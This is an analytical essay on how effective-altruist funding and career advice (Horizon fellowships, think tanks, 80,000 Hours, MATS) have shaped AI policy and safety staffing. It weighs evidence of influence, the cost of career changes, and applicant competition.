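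Horizon sells nothing and takes no positions on policy, so a fellow who helps with an AI bill probably doesn't break any of these rules. But its donors may have interests of their own, and the rules mostly don't cover a sponsor's donors. To address this, Horizon refuses money from anyone who seems to want a particular policy outcome.

Outsiders have trouble checking how well that works. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable as the largest gifts in 2024. Both run donor-advised funds, which pass on money for donors whose names don't have to appear in the filings. The stated purpose of the $7.5 million was "HEALTH". Horizon may well depend less on Moskovitz than it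 used to, but these records don't show whether it does.

Congress could avoid the problem by hiring its own experts. From 1972 until the 1990s it had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports and by the end cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute considers private fellowships broadly good, but asked why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Zwetsloot largely agrees, and has said he hopes programmes like his will become unnecessary. By one estimate, a modern replacement for the office might cost $100 million, and few politicians want to tell voters that Congress needs more staff.

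Publicly funded schemes have weaknesses too. The Presidential Innovation Fellows program, which placed 17 people in ten agencies in 2026, raises no questions about donors because the government funds it. But FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* notes that some earlier fellows lost their jobs in the Trump administration's cuts of February 2025.

### Think tanks and testing institutes

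Think tanks employ more AI specialists than any single fellowship program places. Researchers at RAND or CSET write reports, brief officials and testify to Congress, and many later take government jobs. Jason Matheny, for example, founded CSET, worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House, and then became head of RAND. Think tank researchers have no authority over regulations, but they can spend a year on one question, which congressional aides can almost never do.

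These groups have also depended heavily on one funder. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before it opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, and gave RAND $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity in the spring of 2023. Both groups say that donors have no control over their conclusions, but a donor can still decide which questions get studied by choosing what to fund.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has been moving into the same field. GovAI (2026) announced on 13 November that it had a permanent office in Washington and hoped to expand its American policy research team from five people to dozens in the coming years. Its full-time fellowship there lasts three months and took 13 people in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026. According to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, the next round pays $21,000, and applicants should have a serious interest in using their careers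 to help the world through the arrival of advanced AI. Horizon denies applying any test of this kind.

GovAI also runs a part-time course for people who already work in Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. Three groups have finished it and a fourth was due to finish in December. The Foundation for American Innovation has a similar programme for conservative staff. Training people who already have a government job, their boss's trust and a public salary may be a cheaper way to get expertise into government than finding jobs there for experts. It also avoids most of the argument about who pays their salaries. But a few weeks of evening classes won't teach a legislative aide to judge whether a company's safety tests were any good.

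People with that skill can work for a government body that does the testing. Britain's AI Security Institute is exempt from the usual civil service pay limits, which helps it compete with AI companies for researchers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department and tests models largely by agreement with the companies. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it has legal powers that the other two lack. It needs Europeans who understand AI safety, and employers told 80,000 Hours that such people were particularly hard to find. Public money pays for all three bodies, so their staff don't face the question that journalists soon asked about Horizon.

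### What Politico documented

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was relying on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead on AI legislation, and each of the three senators had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to get a licence to build advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Photographs showed at least two fellows at a closed meeting of senators and technology executives.

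The names and placements are well established, and nobody disputed them. The article's larger claim was that the fellows and the think tanks Open Philanthropy funded were pushing Washington to focus on distant catastrophes rather than bias, misinformation and privacy, which it suggested would suit OpenAI and Anthropic. Its evidence for the fellows' part in this was mostly where they worked. An Open Philanthropy web page said they would help to draft legislation, but Politico identified no clause that a fellow had written and no senator who had changed position because of a fellow. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide on the Senate Commerce Committee said the fellow there had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law to support American chip-making and research.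 These statements aren't strong evidence either, because offices have a reason to play down a fellow's role.

The article's clearest evidence of lobbying involved RAND, a think tank. In April 2023 RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed plan for AI licensing to members of another policy network. He told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and asked them to keep it off the internet. RAND said this was because the plan wasn't finished. Matheny also recommended licensing to Congress, which did not pass a licensing law. That September Matheny became a trustee of a body that helps to oversee Anthropic. RAND said it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts and that he had no financial interest.

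Two ethics specialists objected to the Horizon placements. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called them a conflict of interest and thought that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected that using Horizon hid the link to Open Philanthropy and the AI companies. He wanted full disclosure, and compared the placements to a hypothetical case in which a pro-Israel lobby funded foreign policy aides through a foundation that only looked independent.

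Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not pursue policy goals and that Horizon neither screened for belief in long-term AI risk nor directed fellows to particular offices. He did not answer when asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the organisation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while it was incubating the programme. Both men pointed out that other nonprofits also pay for congressional fellows.

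Politico found a document that casts some doubt on the denial about screening. As late as August 2022, Open Philanthropy described the fellowship as open to candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though the document also welcomed ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. The wording had disappeared from Horizon's site by the time of the article. The wording suggests that the first class may have leaned towards the funder's concerns, but it is weak evidence about later classes.

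Levine also denied that anyone was acting for profit. He said that rules on the most powerful models would burden rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and leave smaller ones alone. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that licensing would entrench those companies because few others could meet the requirements. Both effects are possible, because a small company would pay nothing until it tried to catch up, and would then face a cost that its larger rivals could more easily afford. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic shares into philanthropy. This removes the motive of personal gain, but his causes would still have more money if Anthropic did well.

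Skaggs's remedy seems better than Stretton's, because it would take little effort and would let senators and voters make up their own minds. Stretton's would bar most Horizon AI fellows from working on AI for as long as the institute took Open Philanthropy's money, and the offices would have no one to replace them. But Stretton's argument is still a good reason for Horizon to have broad funding and to let outsiders see where it comes from.

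### Who shaped the controls on chips?

A later Washington Examiner report on Horizon, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, looked in more detail at US controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Many people in effective altruism support these controls, and the newspaper found several connections between them and Horizon. The Trump administration has since attacked effective altruism for promoting "doom", as Forlini (2026) describes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

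| Person or group | Documented | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee | Horizon credits her with work "supporting export controls" | A control was stricter, or came sooner, because of her |
| Fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security | He researched whether controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks | The bureau used his research in a rule |
| Fellow in Senator Jim Banks's office | While hosting the fellow, the office helped write letters about Nvidia's dealings with China; Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 | The fellow worked on the letters or the bill |
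| RAND | Matheny told staff that its analyses had "informed" new controls | The controls would have been different without RAND |

The first two fellows at least worked on the subject, and both received offers to stay in government. The evidence of influence is much weaker for the fellow in Banks's office. Banks's bill would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips, and the Senate added it to its annual defence bill. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped with it. Banks is a Republican who has taken a hard line on China for years, and fellows choose which offices to approach, so someone who wanted to work on chips would naturally have gone to an office like his. His position on China may therefore explain both the bill and the fellow's placement.

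Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors come from across the political spectrum, and that the host organisation alone decides what a fellow does. The Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It quoted someone close to Horizon who said that some fellows were sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism, and it noted that some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI. The Examiner repeated Stretton's criticism from 2023, so the two articles are not separate findings of a conflict.

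The timing also limits how much fellows could have influenced export controls. The first broad controls on selling advanced chips to China date from October 2022, when Horizon's first class was only starting work. Officials who wanted to slow China's military use of AI had reasons for the policy unrelated to effective altruism. Later fellows could still have influenced details such as how powerful a chip must be before a rule covers it, and a technical person in the right office might be able to change that threshold quickly. But neither Horizon's profiles nor the newspaper gives an example.

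Even a fellow with a good idea may run out of time. In *Doing Big Things in Policy*, Schneider's interview with Zwetsloot and Kumar Garg, who runs a philanthropic organisation for science, Garg said it takes a long time to learn how to get a provision into the defence bill. The GAIN AI Act was in the Senate's version of the bill, but Congress left it out of the final law in December 2025.

RAND has a stronger claim to have influenced policy than any of the fellows, because it comes from its chief executive, Matheny, who was in a position to know. According to the Examiner, he said at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's work had informed both the new export controls and an executive action expected the following week. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules that month, and President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. But Matheny was telling his own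 staff that their work mattered, and "informed" could mean anything from supplying a threshold to sending a report that an official read. Stronger evidence would require comparing RAND's drafts with the final text, or asking the officials who wrote it what they would have done without RAND's work. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

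## Has the advice changed careers, and have those careers reduced risk?

RAND's influence on the chip rules is hard to establish, and a career adviser's influence is even less direct, because it works through the people who take the advice. For 80,000 Hours to have reduced the risk from AI, people must have changed jobs, the advice must have caused them to do so, and their new work must have made a catastrophe less likely. There is fairly good evidence that people changed jobs, weaker evidence that the advice was the cause, and very little evidence that AI is safer as a result.

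### Counting career changes

80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* reports 107 "significant plan changes" by December 2013. A change counted if someone had shifted their plans by 20% in a way that was plausibly due to 80,000 Hours. Staff soon became stricter about what counted. 80,000 Hours' *We’ve caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015) describes a survey with 217 responses, in which 85 people said they had significantly changed their plans because of the organisation. Staff accepted 54 of them as new cases. They had already counted 13, and the other 18 had mostly given vague answers or described a change they meant to make later.

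80,000 Hours began to rate each career change at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, because a simple count would give a student who changes course the same weight as a researcher who joins a leading safety team. The rating depended on how much good staff expected the change to do, after allowing for the chance that it would have happened anyway. Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety would often earn 10 points, and becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI could earn 100. By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had recorded nearly 2,000 changes at 1 point, 133 at 10, 20 at 100 and one at 1,000.

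The totals depended on very few people. Staff thought the top rating should be worth 2,000 points, and on that basis they recorded 3,072 points in 2017, the year of the highest-rated change. The total fell by a third in 2018, mainly because they found no other change like it. We can't tell from figures like these whether the advice got better or worse from one year to the next.

The number of small changes was unreliable too, because it depended on how hard staff looked for them. In 2017, 6,680 people, or 0.43% of the website's traffic, filled in an impact survey. In 2018, after 80,000 Hours removed several prominent requests to take part, the number fell to 3,909, or 0.24%. The count of 1-point changes fell from 632 to 487, and staff attributed most of that drop to weaker tracking.

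The way 80,000 Hours recruited respondents to its 2022 user survey favoured positive answers. It promoted the survey in its newsletter, on its podcast and through advertisements, and emailed everyone it had advised and people it already believed it had helped. Team leaders also sent personal messages to people their programmes had affected. Anyone could open the survey, so it has no meaningful response rate. Of those who answered, 1,021 said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. Staff identified 266 who had taken a different job or graduate course and who reported at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't otherwise have done so. Taken at face value, their answers imply that the advice caused between 80 and 266 of those changes.

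### What the recent figures cover

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported results for each service but gave no total for career changes. It knew of 142 people who had found opportunities through the job board in 2024, including some volunteer projects and grants, and thought the true number might be up to three times higher. Its headhunters had carried out 491 searches since 2023 and knew of 24 placements in which their work had made some difference, about one for every 20 searches. People who spoke to an adviser in 2024 rated the usefulness of the calls 6.03 out of 7 on average, but this doesn't show whether they acted on the advice.

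80,000 Hours warned that the review was more positive than it would have been if staff had spent longer on it. It still disclosed that the $4.8 million it had spent over two and a half years on social media advertisements and sponsorship of YouTube videos had not attracted enough promising people to justify the cost. It used its analysis for more than publicity, deciding as a result to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million.

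80,000 Hours later asked 91 employers about its job board and learned of around 181 more placements. Among the 45 employers who gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about a fifth of the top candidates. This is better evidence than a survey of users, because employers can compare those applicants with everyone else who applied. But about half the employers gave no usable answer, and a strong candidate who saw a job on the board might well have found it elsewhere. The employers also received more weak applications from the board than in 2024.

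On its newsletter's front page, 80,000 Hours makes the bigger claim that it has "supported over 1,000 people" in shifting their careers to tackle the risks from AI. It doesn't explain how it counted them. The number is plausible, given how many people its advisers alone have spoken to. But "supported" could describe someone who had already decided to change careers and found a vacancy on the job board, as well as someone who had never thought about AI before hearing the podcast. Qureshi estimates that the field has a few thousand workers. If it has 3,000, then 1,000 people would be a third of it. Helping that many would be a considerable achievement, but the claim doesn't establish that the field would be a third smaller without 80,000 Hours.

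80,000 Hours' published evaluations have become much shorter as the organisation has grown, with annual costs more than tripling between 2020 and 2024. In a forum discussion, staff said the 2021–2022 review was 14 pages long, compared with 42 for 2020 and 109 for 2019, not counting appendices. *Organisational reviews* announces still shorter updates every six months. Brenton Mayer, who had run the impact evaluation, said that donors and staff either gave the cost-effectiveness analyses little weight or preferred to study the underlying material themselves. That is a fair reason to stop writing 100-page reports, but shorter ones leave the public less able to check what is now a larger organisation.

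### Would they have moved anyway?

The best test of these claims came from Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. She asked some of the people behind the most valuable changes in the 2018 review for more detail about what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some described a much smaller role for 80,000 Hours than it had claimed. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* reports that she estimated the review had overstated the organization's effect on the tracked changes by a factor of two. Staff then adopted a stricter standard, and five changes that had earned 100 points or more failed it. 80,000 Hours said the most important mistake it found in 2019 was believing too readily that it had caused career changes.

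Under the new standard, Todd's *80,000 Hours Annual Review* (2021) counted 11 net additions to the list of top changes, along with 188 changes that met simpler criteria. He thought the organisation had produced fewer changes in 2018 or 2019 than in 2017, despite a higher budget.

Staff also invented a unit, the "discounted, impact-adjusted peak year". According to a comment on *80,000 Hours Nov 2020 annual review*, one unit is roughly the good a promising person does in a year at the height of their career, such as someone who is now a postdoctoral researcher on a top problem at a leading university. Mayer listed serious faults in this measure. It took hundreds of hours to compile and lagged by years, and the same rater might score the same case differently on another day. Most of the data came from interviews by 80,000 Hours' own staff, whom people might want to please, and the public couldn't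 read the case studies. The measure also ignored effects on anyone else.

Even a perfect interview would not settle how to divide credit for a career change. In the notes to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours imagines that one group spends 49 hours helping Sally to change career and another spends one hour. If she needed both, each group can claim the entire change, but if either would have been enough, neither can claim any of it. This matters in practice because people usually meet several of the movement's organisations on the way to a job. 80,000 Hours counts a place on the Horizon fellowship or the MATS research programme as a placement from its job board, so the same person can appear in the board's total, in Horizon's figure of over 90% of alumni in policy jobs, and in a course provider's success stories. The sum of these organisations' claims could therefore exceed the number of people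 working in the field.

Retention figures for MATS have the same weakness as Horizon's, because both programmes choose people who already want to do this work.

Open Philanthropy asked people doing promising work what had helped them. Eli Rose ran the survey in late 2020, with at most 217 people answering any question. Most worked on the long-term future or were interested in it. They gave about 40% of the credit for their largest influences to organisations, 30% to particular people they had talked to, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to groups and discussion sites. 80,000 Hours was among a handful of influences that ranked highly on every measure. Rose had thought a few efforts might matter over 100 times more than the rest, but the credit was spread more evenly than that.

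This is good evidence that 80,000 Hours mattered to people whom Open Philanthropy admired. But the survey was by invitation, and Open Philanthropy expected to have missed many people because its advisers didn't know them or had misjudged them. Rose also pointed out that the data came mainly from people who had succeeded. People who had tried to enter the field and given up were mostly absent, as were those whom the advice had put off. In another survey that year, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 9.6% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had negatively affected their involvement in the movement, though more than a third credited its website with a large positive effect on their ability to do good.

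### What a career change costs

Dividing 80,000 Hours' published 2024 spending of $10.38 million by the 142 placements it knew of gives a rough cost of $73,000 per career change. If half of those people would have made the same move anyway, the organisation caused only 71 changes, and the cost of each doubles to about $146,000.

| Placements in 2024 | Cost per placement | Cost per extra change if half would have moved anyway |
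|---|---|---|
| 142 (known) | $73,000 | $146,000 |
| 426 (three times as many) | $24,000 | $49,000 |

These figures are too high in one respect, because attributing the whole budget to the job board leaves out everyone who changed careers after an advising call or a podcast. But the board also lists jobs outside AI, and some placements were not jobs, which makes the figures too low. The assumption that half would have moved anyway is a guess, though Cotra's finding makes it a reasonable one.

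Even $146,000 is within the range that think tanks pay a technical governance researcher for a single year. If an extra recruit does five or ten years of useful work, the cost of finding them is small compared with their salary, so the advice looks like good value. Only a very large error in the count would reverse that. If the work makes things worse, a lower cost per recruit means that the same money does more damage.

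### Credit and blame

Rodriguez calls two recent developments "real wins": California's law on reporting catastrophic risks, and the decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI to let independent evaluators see what they are doing and test their models. Supporters of the movement can also point to company safety frameworks and government testing institutes. Critics note that people and money from the same network helped build the companies themselves.

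| Claimed effect | Connection to the network | Evidence that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators test leading models | METR grew out of the research centre that Christiano founded | A company delayed or changed a release because of an evaluator's findings |
| Companies follow written safety frameworks | Anthropic published an early one in 2023, and Karnofsky later joined to work on it | Managers made a costly decision that they would have avoided without the framework |
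| Governments have testing institutes | A deputy director of Britain's institute joined 80,000 Hours' board | Official papers or ministers' accounts show who proposed the institute and what the alternative was |
| California requires reports on catastrophic risks | Encode, which Rodriguez recommends, promoted the law | Drafts or votes changed after its work, and a company then managed a risk differently |
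| AI companies race harder | Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI, and donors from the movement invested in Anthropic | A rival brought forward a release or an investment in response |

So far, most of the benefits have been changes in procedure. OpenAI's brief pause over Astra's hacking ability is a better sign that testing for dangerous abilities can affect a costly decision, but the company still released the model. Outside evaluation has given people useful information about the danger, but there is less evidence that it has reduced the danger.

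The network's part in creating testing institutes and the California law is harder to isolate. ChatGPT had made politicians everywhere interested in AI, and many people outside effective altruism wanted rules. Rodriguez herself names Bill Gates, Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon and the pope as supporters of tighter limits. The network may still have affected the details, such as a law's focus on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and comparing successive drafts could show whether it did.

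Open Philanthropy's grant probably did little to speed up OpenAI, but there is a stronger case that the effective altruist network sped up AI development through Anthropic. Dario Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy before he helped found the company, Moskovitz and Tallinn were among its first investors, and Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in 2022. Anthropic finished training an early version of Claude that year and held it back, but journalists have reported that OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT partly because of rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If they are right, Anthropic's existence added to the race despite the company's caution.

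It is still unclear how much slower the race would have been without Anthropic. Its founders would probably have kept building powerful models at OpenAI or elsewhere, and Google was developing chatbots too. But a third strong company puts more competitive pressure on the other two. Anthropic's safety framework was influential mainly because the company was a serious competitor, so any assessment of the network's effect should count both that pressure and whatever good the framework did.

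80,000 Hours bears less responsibility for this than the founders and investors do, but its own scoring shows why its overall effect is hard to judge. In 2018 it could award 100 points for a recruit to OpenAI's strategy staff, and by 2024 it was warning readers about the same company. A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, a forum post about its video channel, blamed the frontier AI companies for weakening academia as an independent critic of AI and an adviser to governments. Records of where academics went, and of whom governments asked for advice before and after those moves, would help to test the claim.

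The harm with the clearest link to 80,000 Hours' advice involved biological research rather than AI. Before 2019, an adviser on a call was too relaxed about the dangers of some of this research. The person they advised went on to publish work that advanced their career, but later regretted it because it might help someone develop a dangerous technology. The organisation, at least, knows who was advised, what they were told and what resulted, whereas nobody can trace the effects of a career in AI policy nearly so directly.

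### Sam Bankman-Fried

In 2012 MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was thinking of working on animal welfare, and suggested he could do more good by earning to give. Bankman-Fried became a trader, gave away much of his salary, and later founded Alameda Research and FTX. 80,000 Hours presented him on its website as a positive example and interviewed him on its podcast. When FTX failed in November 2022, about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

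It is tempting either to treat the case as a freak or to conclude that earning to give does harm on average, and the numbers support neither. Suppose that 1,000 people took up earning to give because of the advice, that 999 of them each donate $1 million over a career, and that one commits an $8 billion fraud. The average result is a loss of about $7 million a person. Leave him out, and it is a gain of $1 million. But a single case among 1,000 people is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 180 to one in 40,000. At the higher rate the average person does about $43 million of harm, and at the lower one they do $800,000 of good. (The $8 billion overstates the final loss, because the bankruptcy recovered enough to repay most customers what their accounts had been worth when FTX failed.)

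The case reveals more about how 80,000 Hours measured its effects. In its 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours assumes that a few people often account for most of the impact in the most important areas. A few people can also cause most of the harm. Yet by the end of 2018, it had recorded only five changes for the worse, with a combined score of minus 14, compared with about 6,000 points in total. Earning to give could qualify for 100 points if someone had a realistic prospect of making over $1 million a year and planned to donate to an approved fund. The rating descriptions did not mention how the person would make the money.

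80,000 Hours has since changed how it vets such stories, and the 2023 edition of its career guide put more weight on avoiding harm and used Bankman-Fried as a warning. The same problem is harder to correct for in AI careers. If a few company founders, directors or lead researchers account for most of the effect, good or bad, hundreds of favourable survey answers from everyone else are very weak evidence about the average effect.

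## What is lost when many people enter the same few professions?

When many people follow the same career advice, it can become wrong for later readers, who may compete for jobs that somebody else would have done about as well. Critics of the movement's advice also say that it sends too many people into research, that the recruits think too much alike, and that other good causes lose staff they can't spare.

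### Thousands of applicants

The MATS research fellowship accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a comment on *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers, or 5.7%. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of hiring across the field, says that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

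Jobs attract similar crowds. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on interviews with employers and experienced job-seekers, mentions one organisation that received 670 applications for a single post. A forum user called schizoid rentoid quoted a rejection email in which Coefficient Giving reported over 1,500 applications for a set of vacancies. The user is a weak source, being anonymous and angry about the rejection, but the number is consistent with the others.

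Acceptance rates understate applicants' chances of getting in somewhere, because the same people apply to many programmes. Someone with a 5% chance at each of ten fellowships would have a 40% chance of at least one place if the decisions were independent. The true figure is lower because the programmes look for similar people.

Fellowship places have also multiplied. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, a large number for a field of a few thousand. MATS now runs three rounds a year, and Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. But this may only move the competition from fellowships to jobs. The 80,000 Hours job board has been advertising about 100 AI safety and security jobs a month, and at that rate a year's listings would be about half the number of new fellows. Many jobs never reach a board.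 Barnes, who runs this one, estimates that the movement fills over 80% of its senior posts without advertising them, but those posts are little help to someone finishing a first fellowship. MATS reports that 80% of the people it trained before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but they were looking for jobs when fewer other fellows were competing for them.

### Why employers still report a shortage

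In early 2026 a forum user called Nicolae asked in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* why 80,000 Hours keeps asking for more people if hundreds with elite credentials apply for each job. Barnes gave two explanations on 13 February. The first was that many impressive applicants lack the particular skills a job requires or "high context", his term for detailed knowledge of AI safety or effective altruism. The second was that organisations can't manage many more people, because it is hard to bring in new staff and coordinate their work.

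Both sides can be telling the truth, as an invented example shows. Suppose a field has 100 research leads who can each supervise four juniors, so it has 400 junior places. If 2,000 capable people apply, 1,600 are turned away, while every organisation complains that it can't find the people it needs. Another thousand junior applicants wouldn't create any places, but ten more leads would create 40. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a similar situation, in which experienced researchers are scarce, so employers choose juniors who can work with little supervision and reject people who could have become good with some help.

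Nicolae wasn't satisfied. He thought employers insist on a perfect fit when they have plenty of applicants. Technology companies needed staff during the pandemic, he said, so they hired quickly and trained people who weren't quite ready. The comparison is a little unfair, since a bad hire hurts a nonprofit with 20 employees more than a company with 50,000. But his question about why funders don't spend more on managers and training, if management limits growth, is harder to answer.

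Some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk choosing the wrong person. One senior professional interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Suppose a good hire adds 10 units of good a year, a bad one does 5 units of harm, and the best current candidate has a 60% chance of being good. Hiring that person is worth 4 units a year on average. If an eight-month search made a good hire certain, it would yield 43 units over five years, compared with 20 from hiring today. But if only a year is left, the search yields 3.3 units and hiring today yields 4. An organisation that expects AI to transform research within a year would struggle to justify such a search, even if it always finds the right person.

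Barnes also defends the appeal for recruits by arguing that the world's problems can be short of talent even if the movement isn't. He encourages people to look outside effective altruist organisations, because most of the useful jobs are elsewhere. That is sound advice, but readers who hear that AI safety needs them will reasonably expect a job to exist. 80,000 Hours could publish typical numbers of applicants beside its appeals, so that people know the odds before they give anything up to try.

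### What rejection costs

One applicant, yeedrag (2025), reports in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* having logged 22 hours on a rejected application to MATS. The summer 2026 process was somewhat different, but the log allows a rough estimate of the total time its applicants spent. If the 1,399 people who dropped out before the last stage spent 4 hours each and the other 804 spent 22 hours each, the total was about 23,000 hours, or nearly 12 years of full-time work. By comparison, 126 people in a ten-week fellowship do about 25 years of work in total.

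This effort doesn't make selection very accurate. MATS (2026) compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave its fellows, and concluded that applications explain at most about a quarter of the variation in ratings (a correlation of 0.5). The figures for three separate cohorts were 8%, 34% and 26%. A coding test helped people get in but did not predict how they performed. The analysis suggests that luck decides many close cases, but it doesn't show how well the process screens out unsuitable applicants, because mentors rated only the people MATS admitted.

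A commenter on Nicolae's post proposed that employers stop after about 70 applications, because a bigger pool yields hardly any improvement. The improvement is probably larger than that, though still modest. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 670 applicants will on average score about three-quarters of a standard deviation above the best of 67. If scores correlate with job performance at 0.5, that person will on average be nearly 0.4 standard deviations better at the job. The employer gets this improvement at almost no extra expense, while another 603 people give up evenings to apply.

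Some people give up much more to make the move. At least three of the experienced professionals in the 2026 interviews had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and most interviewees had spent hundreds of hours on the move. A commenter with small children and no degree from a top college wrote that effective altruism seemed "not really intended for someone like me", and wanted organisations to say so openly if that was true.

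Better rejection letters would be an easy improvement. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* examines letters from 20 organisations. Nearly all of them include advice to apply again, and almost half include a recommendation to try BlueDot, which is little use to someone who has finished its courses. The training programme ML4Good has seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicant, including people who narrowly missed a place and people better suited to another track. Since so much of the selection is luck, telling people that they came close would give them a good reason to try again, and telling the others that they did not would save them time.

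### Research and persuasion

Too many people may be preparing for research in particular. At MATS in summer 2026, most applicants and most successful ones had chosen the empirical track:

| Track chosen | Applicants | Offers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
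| Computing infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

Applicants could choose several tracks, so the rows overlap. Even so, about a fifth of applicants were interested in policy and strategy, but such applicants received only 13% of the offers. The imbalance seems to come at least partly from the places on offer, not just from a lack of interest.

The workforce looks more evenly divided, with about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff in the 2025 count of 1,100 people, according to *Field Building Analysis*, a secondary summary. But the non-technical staff include policy researchers and payroll staff as well as people who try to persuade politicians. Michael Dickens, who reviewed gaps in AI safety for Rethink Priorities, cites an estimate from LinkedIn data of three governance researchers for every advocate. He also cites quick estimates that advocacy and other work on getting ideas adopted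 receive less than 10% of the funding that research does. These figures are rough, and he did not seriously try to measure the division himself.

Dickens wants more people to draft bills and persuade legislators to pass them, because research achieves little until governments or companies act on it. He thinks enough is known about useful rules to start, and that more policy research would bring diminishing returns. Research also takes longer to have an effect. It might be ideal to spend 10 or 20 years writing reports and building a consensus, but advanced AI may arrive first. He thinks neither technical research nor policy is likely to prevent extinction, but he is more hopeful about policy, partly because the public favours regulation and California nearly enacted SB 1047.

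The best reply is that advocates need something workable to ask for. The testers who examined OpenAI's Astra model couldn't tell whether it was safe, so a law against releasing unsafe models would have been very hard to apply to it. Better tests would make such a law more useful. Dickens would prefer a moratorium on frontier development, which could work without a safety test. But that also requires research, since he says people still need to work out how to enforce one.

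Advocates also struggle to learn what works. A grantmaker quoted anonymously in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that political campaigners get little clear feedback and often disagree about which of their own actions helped. Campaigns can backfire too. Dickens found in earlier research that peaceful protests tend to win public support, and infers that milder forms of advocacy are probably safe, though he has no direct evidence for this. He accepts that much past advocacy on AI did backfire, because telling people about AI's future importance encouraged some of them to build it.

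In a simple model, each doubling of spending on research removes a fixed amount of risk, and each doubling of spending on advocacy removes another fixed amount. The best split is in proportion to those two amounts, so anyone defending the present ten-to-one split in favor of research has to believe that doubling research spending removes ten times as much risk as doubling advocacy spending. Few people who think companies ignore inconvenient research would accept that. The case for moving some people into advocacy is therefore fairly good, although Dickens's figures are too rough to determine how many.

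### A shared way of thinking

People in every part of the field may also be making the same mistakes. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues studied how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas, looking at its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that several groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. Building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A student might join a reading group, take a job through the same network, and later write the papers that the next reading group discusses.

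*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a warning about monoculture from this study and notes how heavily the community relies on trust and reputation. But Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community. They did not compare it in depth with others or measure how often its members were wrong, so the study can't show that AI safety is more uniform than, for example, macroeconomics.

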